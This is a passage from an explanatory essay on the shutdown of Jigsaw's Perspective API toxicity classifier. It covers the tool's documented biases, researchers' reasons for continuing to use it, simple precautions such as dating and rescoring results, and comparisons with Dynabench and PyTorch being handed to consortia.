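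People kept using Perspective after its flaws were known. Jigsaw's own researchers published evidence of bias against identity words in 2018, and Pozzobon and colleagues described the effects of retraining in 2023. The archive includes data from papers published in 2025 and 2026 that used Perspective to evaluate language models. Its use is ending because Google decided to shut it down.

However, people can have good reasons to keep using a flawed tool. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on real social media posts and found that it detected hate speech poorly, but still better than classifiers built by academics. Commercial alternatives often cost money, and audits found serious errors in those too. By the test Liebowitz and Margolis propose, it isn't clear that most users had a better tool available.

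Hartmann and colleagues think researchers had the technical ability to build a better tool, but that universities and funders gave too little credit for such work. They may be right, though without a cost estimate it is hard to tell whether a shared tool was realistic.

There is a stronger case that the harm from how researchers used Perspective was avoidable. Without a new classifier, they could have recorded the date of each score, rescored old text before making a comparison, and had people check a sample. These precautions took little time or money while the service was running, and from 2023 a published paper explained why they were necessary. But copying scores from earlier papers was easier and had become normal practice.

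*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* is a position paper arguing for independent tools, and it concentrates on what went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that it may not reflect cases where Perspective worked well. They also point out that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw was so open. Unlike most competitors, Jigsaw published datasets, papers and evaluations of its own biases. The long list of flaws is therefore no evidence that Perspective was worse than its competitors.

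### Defaults that companies revised or handed over

Some convenient choices don't last this long. Google changed the default for Gemini's adjustable filters from medium to off between 2024 and 2026. A company can change a setting like that by itself, but a shared measure is harder to replace because its value comes from many people using it, and anyone who switched alone could no longer compare their results with earlier work.

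A tool can also continue after its maker stops running it. Facebook's AI researchers created Dynabench, a platform where people write examples that are easy for humans but difficult for AI models. In 2022 it moved to the consortium MLCommons. Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples when MLCommons announced that it would develop it. Facebook Research's *Dynabench* page now directs contributors to the new version.

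Meta did something similar with PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models. In September 2022, it moved PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, with Meta, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS, AMD and NVIDIA as founding members of the new PyTorch Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2022). These companies were willing to support a library that many of their own products and customers used.

Hartmann and colleagues think Jigsaw should have followed Dynabench's example. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Dynabench and PyTorch were open-source software, while Perspective is a running service that relied partly on private data, including 16 million moderated comments from The New York Times. A new owner would have had to pay for the computing power to answer hundreds of millions of requests a day, and might have needed permission to keep using the data.

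Jigsaw could still release part of the service. The researchers ask it to publish the models for each language and the labelling instructions, which they believe would cost very little. Researchers could then score new text on their own computers and investigate biases they have so far only been able to measure from outside. The closure notice doesn't mention any such release.
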